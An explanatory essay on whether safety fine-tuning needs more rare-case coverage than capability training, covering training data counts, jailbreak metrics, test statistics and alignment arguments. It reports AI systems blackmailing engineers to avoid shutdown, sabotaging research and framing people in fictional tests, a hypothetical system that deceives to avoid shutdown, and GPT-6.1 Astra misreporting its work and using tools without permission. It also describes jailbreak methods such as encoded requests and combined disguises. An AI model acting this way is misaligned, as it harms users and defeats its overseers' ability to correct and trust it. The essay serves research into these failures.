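# Does safety fine-tuning need more rare-case coverage than capability training?

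## What safety fine-tuning, capability training and long-tail coverage are

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their abilities and safe behavior in largely different parts of their training. Capability training teaches a model knowledge and skills, such as languages, arithmetic, programming and chemistry. Safety fine-tuning, which mostly comes afterwards, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and act harmlessly. Both use examples, and no set of examples can include everything users will later type, so much depends on how the model handles cases its training left out.

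The question is whether safety fine-tuning needs disproportionately more examples of rare situations than capability training does. One reason to think it does is that safety failures can do more harm. A model that gets an obscure date wrong wastes someone's time, while a model that helps with a poison in an equally obscure case may kill someone. But more harmful failures aren't necessarily harder to train away, and answering the question depends largely on keeping harm and training difficulty separate.

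### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. After a wrong guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey from more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model can continue a text on nearly any subject but does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them.

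Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, and to add safety they mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the loss that this training minimizes as the negative log-probability of each token in the target answer, summed over the answer and averaged over all the examples, both general and safety-related. The formula is the same for refusals and other answers, so if refusals need more examples, the reason must be in the data, in what the model has already learned in pretraining, or in how strictly people judge the result.

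In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, and training rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards depend on what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they depend on an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, whereas harmlessness is usually a matter of judgment, though there are exceptions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 550 billion weights, describes office tasks in which a document contains a planted malicious instruction and the log of the model's actions shows whether it obeyed. Many developers also use preference tuning, in which each example is a pair of answers to one request and training shifts the model toward the better answer.

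### How much safety data there is

Safety fine-tuning uses very little data compared with pretraining. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens and prepared about 135,000 safety examples for supervised fine-tuning. About 45,000 of these were in English, and the rest were machine-translated, with about 15,000 in each of six other languages. For the same stage, NVIDIA collected 3.7 million mathematics examples, not counting proofs, and 3.5 million competitive programming examples. For another model in the family, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples and 822,000 conversations that involve tools.

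A second developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all its training data, which allows a closer count. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Safety prompts make up about 5% of the prompts in the Instruct version's supervised fine-tuning (110,295 of 2,152,112) and about 10% in preference tuning. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that safety prompts in that preference data average 54 tokens and the preferred answers 612. If the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning are about as long, they total about 73 million tokens, or one token of safety data for every 80,000 of pretraining. This estimate is rough and omits an earlier round of fine-tuning that the Instruct model went through, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

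These numbers are limited evidence on the question because they show how much data developers use for safety, which may differ from how much safety requires. We would expect a tiny safety set if safe behavior took little data to learn, but also if developers were leaving most rare cases uncovered. Pretraining data far exceeds fine-tuning data for every subject, including mathematics, so the comparison within fine-tuning is more informative. There, NVIDIA's mathematics examples outnumber its safety examples by about 27 to 1.

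The two kinds of training are also less separate than the definitions suggest. NVIDIA put questions about moral scenarios into the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some developers filter harmful material out of the pretraining text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes placing safety data in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, then checking whether its effect survives later fine-tuning that contains no safety examples. A count of fine-tuning examples leaves out these measures, as well as whatever a model learns from the warnings, refusals and moral arguments in ordinary text.

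### Jailbreaks, refusals and safe answers

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model do what its safety fine-tuning taught it to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, jailbreaks have become harder to find, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which commonly means either the share of attack attempts on which the model complies or the share of harmful requests on which it complies at least once. Suppose an attacker tries 50 harmful requests 100 times each and succeeds 50 times in all, spread over 25 of the requests. The attack success rate is then 1% per attempt but 50% per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats any such rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity and sets two conditions for comparing rates: it must make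 sense to compare the underlying quantities, and each rate must validly measure its own.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also track false refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models were trained on refusals alone. Three were refusing over 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Adding helpful answers to the training data partly restored the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models trained on the best mixtures refused about 90 to 93% of harmful requests, but also 14 to 23% of harmless ones. Safety fine-tuning therefore has to teach models to make this distinction, including in rare cases where a harmful request looks innocent or an innocent one looks harmful.

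A model can respond safely to a dangerous request without refusing, for example by explaining the danger, giving only general information, or pointing to a source of help. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) put 1,840 unsafe questions to four small models after further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. One automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful and another whether it complied with the request. For models fine-tuned on a general instruction-following dataset, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, which means some answers were safe without being refusals. In the smallest model, harmfulness often fell while compliance rose over successive passes through the fine-tuning data, so tracking only refusals would have suggested that the model was getting less safe.

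The automatic judges also make errors. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered the safety questions with a single letter, and the harmfulness judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The researchers think the judge scored a lack of capability as a lack of safety. The models had 1 to 8 billion weights, and the gap between the measures may be different in larger ones, but the distinction does not depend on size. The number of cases in which a model fails is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a failure.

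### Long tail, coverage and coverage cost

Most requests to a chat assistant resemble many others. The rest make up the long tail, which consists of situations that are each rare but together account for a substantial share of cases, or of risk. For example, if 10,000 different situations each turn up in 1 out of 100,000 requests, together they make up 10% of all requests.

Coverage is the share of situations met in use for which training included something similar enough to produce the right behavior. A few thousand examples may cover nearly all of the tail if the model draws a broad lesson from each, but millions may leave large gaps if it learns only to decline particular wordings. The difference shows in how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Coverage therefore depends on both the examples and the model, and can't be determined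 from the size of a dataset alone.

The coverage requirement is the multiple by which training data or effort must grow to cut the failure rate by a given factor. Suppose a model trained on 100,000 examples fails 1% of the time. If 100,000 more examples bring the failure rate down to 0.5%, halving it takes twice the data. If 900,000 more are needed, halving it takes ten times the data. Safety fine-tuning could use far less data in total than capability training and still have the higher coverage requirement, if each further cut in its failure rate took a larger multiple of the data already used.

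### What a failure rate means in use and in testing

Two short calculations show why rare failures matter and why they are hard to see.

If a model fails on 1 request in 100,000 and users send it 10 million requests a day, the expected number of failures is 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same rule to turn test results into expected incidents, and finds that the comparison between models depends on the definition of failure. One of Google's Gemma models does much worse when every answer that does not refuse counts as a failure than when only harmful answers do, since 14% of its outputs were not refusals.

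The failure rate also depends on which requests are counted. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, an invented figure, so that a model receiving 10 million requests a day gets 10,000 harmful ones. If all 100 of its daily failures are compliance with harmful requests, it fails on 0.001% of all requests but 1% of harmful ones. On a benchmark of harmful prompts, the same model would refuse 99%, which would look like a good result.

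The other calculation starts from the test. Testers draw 1,000 requests at random from the kind that the model will meet, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1-p)^1000. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, the testers set

(1-p)^1000 = 0.05

and solve for p, which gives about 0.003, or 0.3%. With any higher rate, at least one failure would have turned up in more than 95% of such tests. So the clean test shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. On 10 million requests a day, a model just under that line would fail nearly 30,000 times. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives almost the same answer for any test of reasonable size, and it follows that showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 items without a single failure. The bound is old statistics: *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*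 (2026) traces it to papers of 1934 and 1983.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to the tests that AI developers use. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. For the largest of the study's eight suites, with 2,100 items, the bound is 0.14%. These bounds are optimistic because the calculation assumes independent items, and benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test is only as informative as one with roughly 29% as many independent items.

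The other assumption, that test items resemble real use, is even weaker. A test with no failures on one kind of input puts no limit on failures with another kind, unless there is some reason to link the two. When Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also points out that users often send orders of magnitude more queries than testers did, and so reach failures that the testers had no realistic chance of seeing.

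### Standards, comparisons and views

How low the failure rate has to be depends on the standard applied. An average-case standard measures a system's mean performance over typical inputs, while a worst-case standard requires that no input, even one an attacker chose, makes it fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that evaluations of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, center on mean success. They exclude safety from their overall score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. Aviation uses a third standard, which requires a very low failure rate under natural conditions, without an attacker. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

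Capability and safety can each be held to either the lenient standard or the strict one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a very strict standard to school mathematics, using a million evaluation samples per problem template. On one template, an open model from OpenAI failed 0.0254% of the time and a specialist mathematics model failed 0.0614% of the time. Ordinary accuracy scores would have shown both as near perfect. Safety results, by contrast, often come as averages, such as the larger Olmo 3.1 Instruct model's safety score of 89.5 out of 100. A claim that safety needs more coverage may therefore reflect a difference in subject, standard or source of input, and it helps to consider these separately.

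1. The equal-standard comparison gives safety and capability the same amount of data and demands the same failure rate of both. Any difference that remains belongs to the subject itself.
2. The usual-standard comparison judges each as people normally judge it, which tends to mean average performance for capability and rare or worst failures for safety. It is closest to what developers face, but a difference here may come entirely from the standards.
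3. The random-versus-attacker comparison holds the model fixed and changes who picks the inputs. If 1 input in 100,000 makes a model fail, random users will seldom meet it. An attacker who finds it can send nothing else.

There are three main views. The first is that safety generalizes less far than capability, so jailbreaks succeed on inputs that a model has the skills to handle but its safety training doesn't cover. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call this hypothesis mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. The second is that a model can learn safe behavior from little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing earlier work, reports that making refusals about 5% of the fine-tuning examples is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The third is that the effort required depends on how much reliability people demand, whatever the subject, since even a tiny failure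 rate adds up over enough attempts. These views conflict most directly when safety and capability are held to the same standard, but elsewhere they can overlap. Someone can think that a few thousand examples teach a model most of what it needs to know about harm, and also that the last few failures are extremely hard to remove when an attacker is looking for them.

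## The view that capability generalizes further than safety

The view that safety generalizes less far than capability has two forms. The broad form is about an AI system's goals, and its proponents mostly have in mind future systems far more capable than today's. The narrow form is about refusals and grew out of attempts to explain jailbreaks. The narrow form leads fairly directly to a prediction about training examples, while the broad form needs an extra premise to support one.

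People who argue for the broad form usually talk about alignment, the degree to which a system's goals and behavior match what its developers, or people in general, want from it. Refusing harmful requests, such as one for help with a poison, is a small part of alignment, because a system could refuse them all and still pursue its own aims when nobody was checking.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a well-known case for the broad form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI system will start to do well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behavior will prove shallow at the same moment.

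Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to explain why good test results would not reassure him. OpenMind trains its systems in many video games and simulations. They learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for having little impact. They also answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it out of a reasoning error, convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that lesson still holds in new situations. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown, by deception if that is useful.

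Soares explains the difference by comparing general skill to an attractor well, a low point that a ball will roll into from many starting places. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. But accurate beliefs and good plans serve almost any goal, so the goal is a free parameter, and no comparable force pulls it toward what the developers want. "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into," he writes. He adds that growing skill would damage existing good behavior, since a system with nearly any goal will achieve more of it if nobody switches the system off.

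A related argument is that capability has a shorter description than alignment. If a few compact principles account for good reasoning, while "what people want" takes many words to specify, a training process that favors simple solutions should reach general skill first. One standard way to formalize that preference is to halve a rule's starting probability for each extra bit in its description. A rule that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out 2^20, or about a million, times less likely. But 20 yes-or-no judgments could make up for that difference if each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities.

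Specifying human values presumably takes far more than 20 bits. One reply is that the model has already learned a great deal about them from pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to point to what is there. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarize text cost only thousands. This shows that directing an existing skill can be cheap. It doesn't show that the model will still behave as intended in rare cases, and a summarizer that occasionally fails is still useful.

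Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread an organism's genes, and it produced people who enjoy food and sex. When people became able to reason about genes, they didn't make spreading them their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms. On his reading, human skill carried over to a world very unlike the one that shaped it, but the "goal" of natural selection did not.

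This analogy has drawn a lot of criticism. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) among the contributions to the debate. One objection is that selection among genes is the wrong comparison, because training a neural network is more like a brain learning from experience within a single lifetime. Another is that humans pulled ahead of other animals because of culture, without any sudden leap in the individual brain. Soares himself grants that people who can foresee the problem and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection had. The analogy also rests on a single case, and its likeness to AI training is disputed.

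The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects good answers from any system that has not yet taken the sharp left turn. He admits that, if he is right, skeptics will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, but he doesn't specify the thresholds.

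### Errors of skill and errors of value

A more recent version of the argument needs no sudden leap. It starts from how training goes wrong in practice, and has five premises.

1. Developers never fully know what their training rewards. Data contain wrong labels, software contains bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered.
2. General skill pays off anyway. If a developer means to train a model on weather records and loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will know less about weather than planned but more about the world than before.
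3. Good values pay off only if the developer has built the reward with care. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training favors agreeableness. A model that pauses to ask whether its ten-millionth mathematics exercise is worth doing may lose out to one that simply does it.
4. A capable agent corrects its own errors of skill, because they get in the way of whatever it is trying to do.
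5. Nothing outside the agent corrects its values in the same way.

If all this is right, somewhat sloppy training can still produce a skilled model, but it leaves lasting flaws in the model's values.

The argument depends mostly on its last two premises, which two contrasting examples illustrate. Suppose that nearly all the logarithm problems in a model's training data happened to have answers beginning with the digit 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms, since it had to get the other digits right, but it also learned to strongly expect a leading 2. Later it needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000 for an engineering calculation, and it answers 2.699 instead of about 3.699. The model can catch the mistake by raising 10 to the power of 2.699, which gives about 500, not 5,000. If it skips this check, its simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm may give absurd results. Either way, it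 has a reason to trace the error and a way to recognize the right answer without a developer's help.

Suppose a developer's training data, meant to teach a model to be nice, gives slightly better scores for flattering the rater. The model comes to value things that seem nice, but also to value making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice this second tendency, but no wrong calculation or failed simulation shows that the tendency is a mistake. The model can judge it only by its current values, which include the flaw. It might decide to drop the flattery, but it might just as easily drop the niceness or merge the two into a new trait that leads to quite different behavior.

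The contrast seems right for these examples, but it applies to only part of capability and part of safety. A model can correct its own errors of skill only where it sees the result. A model that has learned the wrong date for an obscure treaty may never see anything that contradicts it, so self-correction does little for rare facts. Many safety failures are also partly errors of skill. If a model helps with a dangerous request because it didn't recognize the danger, a more capable model might catch the mistake. The argument applies most clearly to a model that recognizes the harm and helps anyway.

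Some alignment researchers also reject the step from flawed feedback to flawed goals. They point out that training uses feedback to strengthen some of a model's internal processes and weaken others, which doesn't necessarily make the model pursue the feedback itself. People also learn from rewards, and most don't devote their lives to maximizing them. Suppose a model tells a tester that it hates dogs and then denies having said so, and the developer penalizes the denial. The penalty weakens whatever produced the lie. The model may learn to be honest in situations where a person would lie, or it may learn something much stranger, but it won't necessarily learn to seek high scores.

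That is a good objection to the claim that any gap between the reward and the developers' wishes becomes the model's goal. It is less reassuring about rare cases. Someone still has to notice when training has taught the wrong lesson, and people often can't tell, even in hindsight. The objection also doesn't establish how broadly a model generalizes from one penalized lie. A few penalties would prevent much of the lying if the model learns not to lie in general, but if it learns only not to lie in conversations about dogs, the developer still has nearly all the work to do.

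A different reply disputes the fifth premise. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing knows a good deal about what people value, so it could use that knowledge as an outside reference for checking its own conduct, much as it checks a logarithm. Defenders of the argument answer that the model would first need a desire to do this, strong enough to govern its decisions, and that developers would have to instill that desire through the same imperfect training. This seems correct, but reliably instilling one desire could take far fewer examples than correcting thousands of separate flaws.

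Safety training might still need some unusual examples. "Do what people value" and "do what people approve of" lead to the same action in nearly every ordinary situation. If they differ in 1 situation out of 10,000, a developer sampling at random needs about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of including even one where they differ. A developer who already knows where they differ can write such examples directly, and may not need many. In that case, safety training would need to cover rare cases but would not need a large amount of data.

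### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues wanted to explain why jailbreaks work, not what goals future systems will have, and they proposed two failure modes.

Competing objectives occur when a model's safety training conflicts with its training to predict text and follow instructions. Some jailbreaks exploit this conflict by wording a harmful request so that a refusal would disobey a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model can't satisfy both objectives, and sometimes it complies with the harmful request.

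Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training, so "the model has many capabilities not covered by safety training", as Wei and colleagues put it. Their clearest example is a harmful request written in a text encoding. A large model learned the encoding during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it. Its safety training probably contained no text this unnatural, so it never learned to refuse encoded requests. Ciphers, unusual output formats and translation into other languages can have the same effect.

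Only mismatched generalization predicts a coverage cost, in extra data for each further cut in the failure rate. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the quantity that training maximizes. In InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, that quantity had roughly this form:

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (success at predicting pretraining text)

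β and γ are weights the developer chooses. As long as they are above zero, the model that scores best overall will generally give up some reward, including reward for safe behavior, to stay close to its earlier version. Adding examples of rarer situations would not remove this trade-off. The researchers suggest that a full solution may require a different training method, such as one that builds in human values from pretraining onward.

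With mismatched generalization, by contrast, failures occur where safety examples are missing. To prevent these failures, developers must add examples there or get the existing ones to generalize further. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that handle images as well as text, explicitly links the problem to rare cases, placing it especially in "long-tail" domains where safety training is limited.

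Safety training could need a very large number of examples, because disguises can be combined. Ten simple ways of disguising a request give 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, if order doesn't matter and each is either present or absent. Twenty give 1,048,575. If every combination needed its own training examples, safety training could never cover them all. But 20 sets of examples would be enough if a model that had learned to recognize each disguise separately could also recognize them together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) centers on the hypothesis that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined.

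Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models alone will not solve the problem and may worsen it, since safety training must cover each new skill. They found that GPT-4 could follow encoded requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand. A filter that can't decode such requests will not catch the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues propose "safety-capability parity", which means making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

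Their explanation, however, is mainly about the data, not about safety as a subject. Safety training covers less because developers give it fewer and less varied examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives the same explanation, and adds that limited data make safety training prone to overfitting, which means learning the particular patterns in the training examples too closely. All of this could be true even if a safety example taught a model just as much as a mathematics example. Safety data are such a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's training that almost any skill taught with so little data might have gaps. So mismatched generalization can be real, and can explain many jailbreaks, without showing that safety would need more coverage than capability if both had the same data and the same target.

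### The premise that connects goals to coverage

The broad arguments have a different gap. Even if nothing pulls a model's goals toward human values, it doesn't follow that developers need many examples of rare situations. That conclusion also requires a premise we can call piecemeal learning, which is that training a model to behave well in one kind of situation improves its behavior there and in closely similar situations, but not much elsewhere.

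If this premise holds, safety training needs more rare-case coverage than capability training. Values don't correct themselves, so developers have to do it, and each correction affects only a small range of situations. Once developers have covered the common situations, they can lower the failure rate further only by finding and covering increasingly rare ones. Capability training needs less of this work because experience of the world fills some of the gaps.

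Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a blog essay on models that resist correction, comes close to stating the premise. As it describes AI companies' default plan, a new model's goals form a landscape of peaks and troughs that depends on the exact questions used in training. Users come across the troughs, and developers fill them in one by one by training against each failure. *Broadening the training set for alignment* treats the problem similarly and proposes widening training to cover more types of decisions and more contexts. It says the new types could include decisions about whether to evade human control, but warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

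The premise could be false if models learn values in larger pieces than it assumes. On one theory, a model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly selects among them, so a modest amount of training toward "helpful" and "harmless" selects a whole character. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes the hopeful conclusion that a few dozen examples might be enough to point a model toward what humans mean by "good". The essay is skeptical and treats the theory as an incomplete account of how models behave. But if the theory is even roughly right about present models, ordinary safe behavior could require little training coverage.

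A model might also fail in a worse way, by learning a coherent but wrong goal and behaving well in training because good behavior serves that goal. OpenMind's system is such a model, or might as well be, since it passes every test the company has and would pass more of the same kind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes the aim as models that behave well for the right reasons, so that people can be confident about situations they can't check. No amount of good behavior in situations people can check quite establishes that a model has the right reasons. Taken at full strength, the broad argument therefore predicts that more safety examples eventually stop helping, rather than that safety needs more of them.

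### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent OpenAI model was more capable than its predecessors but less safe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it tended to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

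Someone who thinks capability generalizes further than safety would expect this, but other explanations also fit. Training that rewards finished tasks may have taught the model to push ahead, which would be an example of competing objectives. The safety examples may have covered short conversations better than long tasks, which would be mismatched generalization. Or a change in OpenAI's methods may have weakened safety training that had worked before. The problems also led to worse results on OpenAI's own alignment tests, so they were not necessarily rare.

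The regression was also not part of a steady trend. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, that model was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision to cancel a release also depends on the company's standards. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI might have released the same model if its standards were lower. To find out whether missing coverage caused the deception and overreach, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with more varied safety examples, keep everything else the same, and see whether those problems went away.

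## The view that safe behavior can be learned from little data

One view is that a model has already learned from ordinary text what people consider good and bad, so a small amount of training can bring out good behavior even in situations unlike any of the examples. If models instead learn good behavior piecemeal, safety training needs a great many examples. One argument for the first view dates from 2024. Most of the experiments came out in 2026, and their results are mixed.

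### Judging an outcome and producing it

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), prompted by a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the answers people prefer, then uses it to score the first model's answers during training. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it scores. Millidge thinks something similar is true of values in general, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. A system's judgment should therefore hold up in new situations at least as well as its skills do.

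Some of Millidge's evidence comes from machine learning. A reward model is often only a small component attached to a large language model, and developers have never needed much effort to train it. Language models also seem to judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do. Millidge finds this unsurprising, since people love to discuss their values and the training text includes those discussions. On this account, a model learns human values during pretraining with almost no extra effort from developers.

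His other evidence is more general. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and young children know very well what they want long before they are any good at getting it. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, but a system that isn't sure how to achieve something has no such simple rule.

An assistant that follows the rule about doubt by always assuming the worst will refuse a lot of harmless requests. The comparison with proofs is also limited, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line, while the harm in a request may come from what the user plans to do with the answer.

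A bigger problem is that knowing what is good doesn't guarantee doing it. Millidge argues against the idea that AI systems will fail to understand human values as they become more capable. Soares's argument doesn't depend on that idea, since he expects a system to answer moral questions well and still pursue its own goals. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a model. He also grants that a reward model can have weak spots, which a more powerful model might find if it were trained directly to get high scores.

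How much rare-case coverage safety fine-tuning needs depends on how much training it takes to make a model act on judgments it can already make. If it takes little, examples from one kind of situation should improve behavior in very different kinds, and explaining why an action is wrong should help more than adding examples of a model avoiding it. Anthropic's experiments provide evidence on both predictions.

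### Training Claude on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own, sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company trained this behavior away. In the main experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various datasets, then gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the further training, it did so 22% of the time on average.

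The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The misbehavior rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though it's hard to imagine much better coverage of the test scenarios.

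The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used in its ordinary training, and this worked even less well. They think the reward model was a poor judge of how to behave in this setting. This is some evidence against Millidge's argument, which implies that a reward model should handle a new setting better than the model it scores.

Changing the answers helped. While generating new transcripts, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction, for example to be transparent and to respect society's established rules, and they deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts still turned down the unethical option, but it was more likely to discuss its values instead of simply ignoring the opportunity. Training on the best version brought the misbehavior rate down to about 3%, and roughly tripling that dataset, to about 85 million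 tokens, brought it to about 1%. With only these two rounded figures, we can't tell whether cutting the rate by another two-thirds would also take three times as much data.

All of these transcripts resembled the tests, but in the most efficient dataset the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be free to act on more of the network without human approval, since attackers now move faster than the approval process. The assistant declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid, and suggests letting the software act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. Nobody threatens to shut the assistant down, and it has no private emails to exploit. Yet 3 million tokens of such advice improved Sonnet 4's behavior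 on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior.

A comparison between released models supports this. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

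The dataset was small, but much of the effort went into the quality of each example. Claude drafted and revised each request, then drafted an answer and rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. The constitution is a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped revising the requests, the misbehavior rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full procedure. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%. Training on the first drafts of the answers therefore achieved very little, while training on the rewritten answers removed nearly all of the failures.

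A team at Google DeepMind came to a similar conclusion after training Gemini 3 Flash on conversations of this kind. They advise developers with limited budgets to reserve their best models for criticizing and rewriting answers, and suggest that this may work because criticism is easier than generation. This is a small-scale version of Millidge's point that a model can recognize and repair the faults in an answer even if it would not have written the better version unaided.

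### What the earlier training had left uncovered

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible explanations for Claude 4's behavior: its safety training accidentally rewarded it, another part of its training had a bad side effect, or the safety training left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. It didn't show the model how to behave as an agent that reads emails and uses tools.

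They think that in that unfamiliar setting Claude fell back on habits from pretraining, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it the way stories about AI often go. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if its safety training partly depended on the name. Another is that misbehavior fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new data, which would be odd if reinforcement learning were causing the misbehavior.

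This diagnosis partly supports both sides. Claude 4's conduct as an agent is a good example of mismatched generalization. But the gap was one large region rather than thousands of tiny ones, and Anthropic closed most of it with examples from outside that region. For narrower problems, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak, the researchers still think training directly on the problem is sensible.

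Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness mostly used harmful requests in plain chat. The researchers added tool descriptions to some of this training and varied the system prompts more, but left the user requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model's behavior on agent tests improved faster. The effect was small but significant. It suggests that some apparent gaps in coverage of harmful situations are actually gaps in format variety, which developers can fill much more easily, without writing new requests.

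### Documents and stories about good behavior

If a model falls back on pretraining habits in unfamiliar situations, another remedy is to change those habits. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents written by Claude, including discussions of the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, and then gave it a small amount of general chat training. A large, well-constructed set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described events as ordinary as a difficult conversation with a user. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

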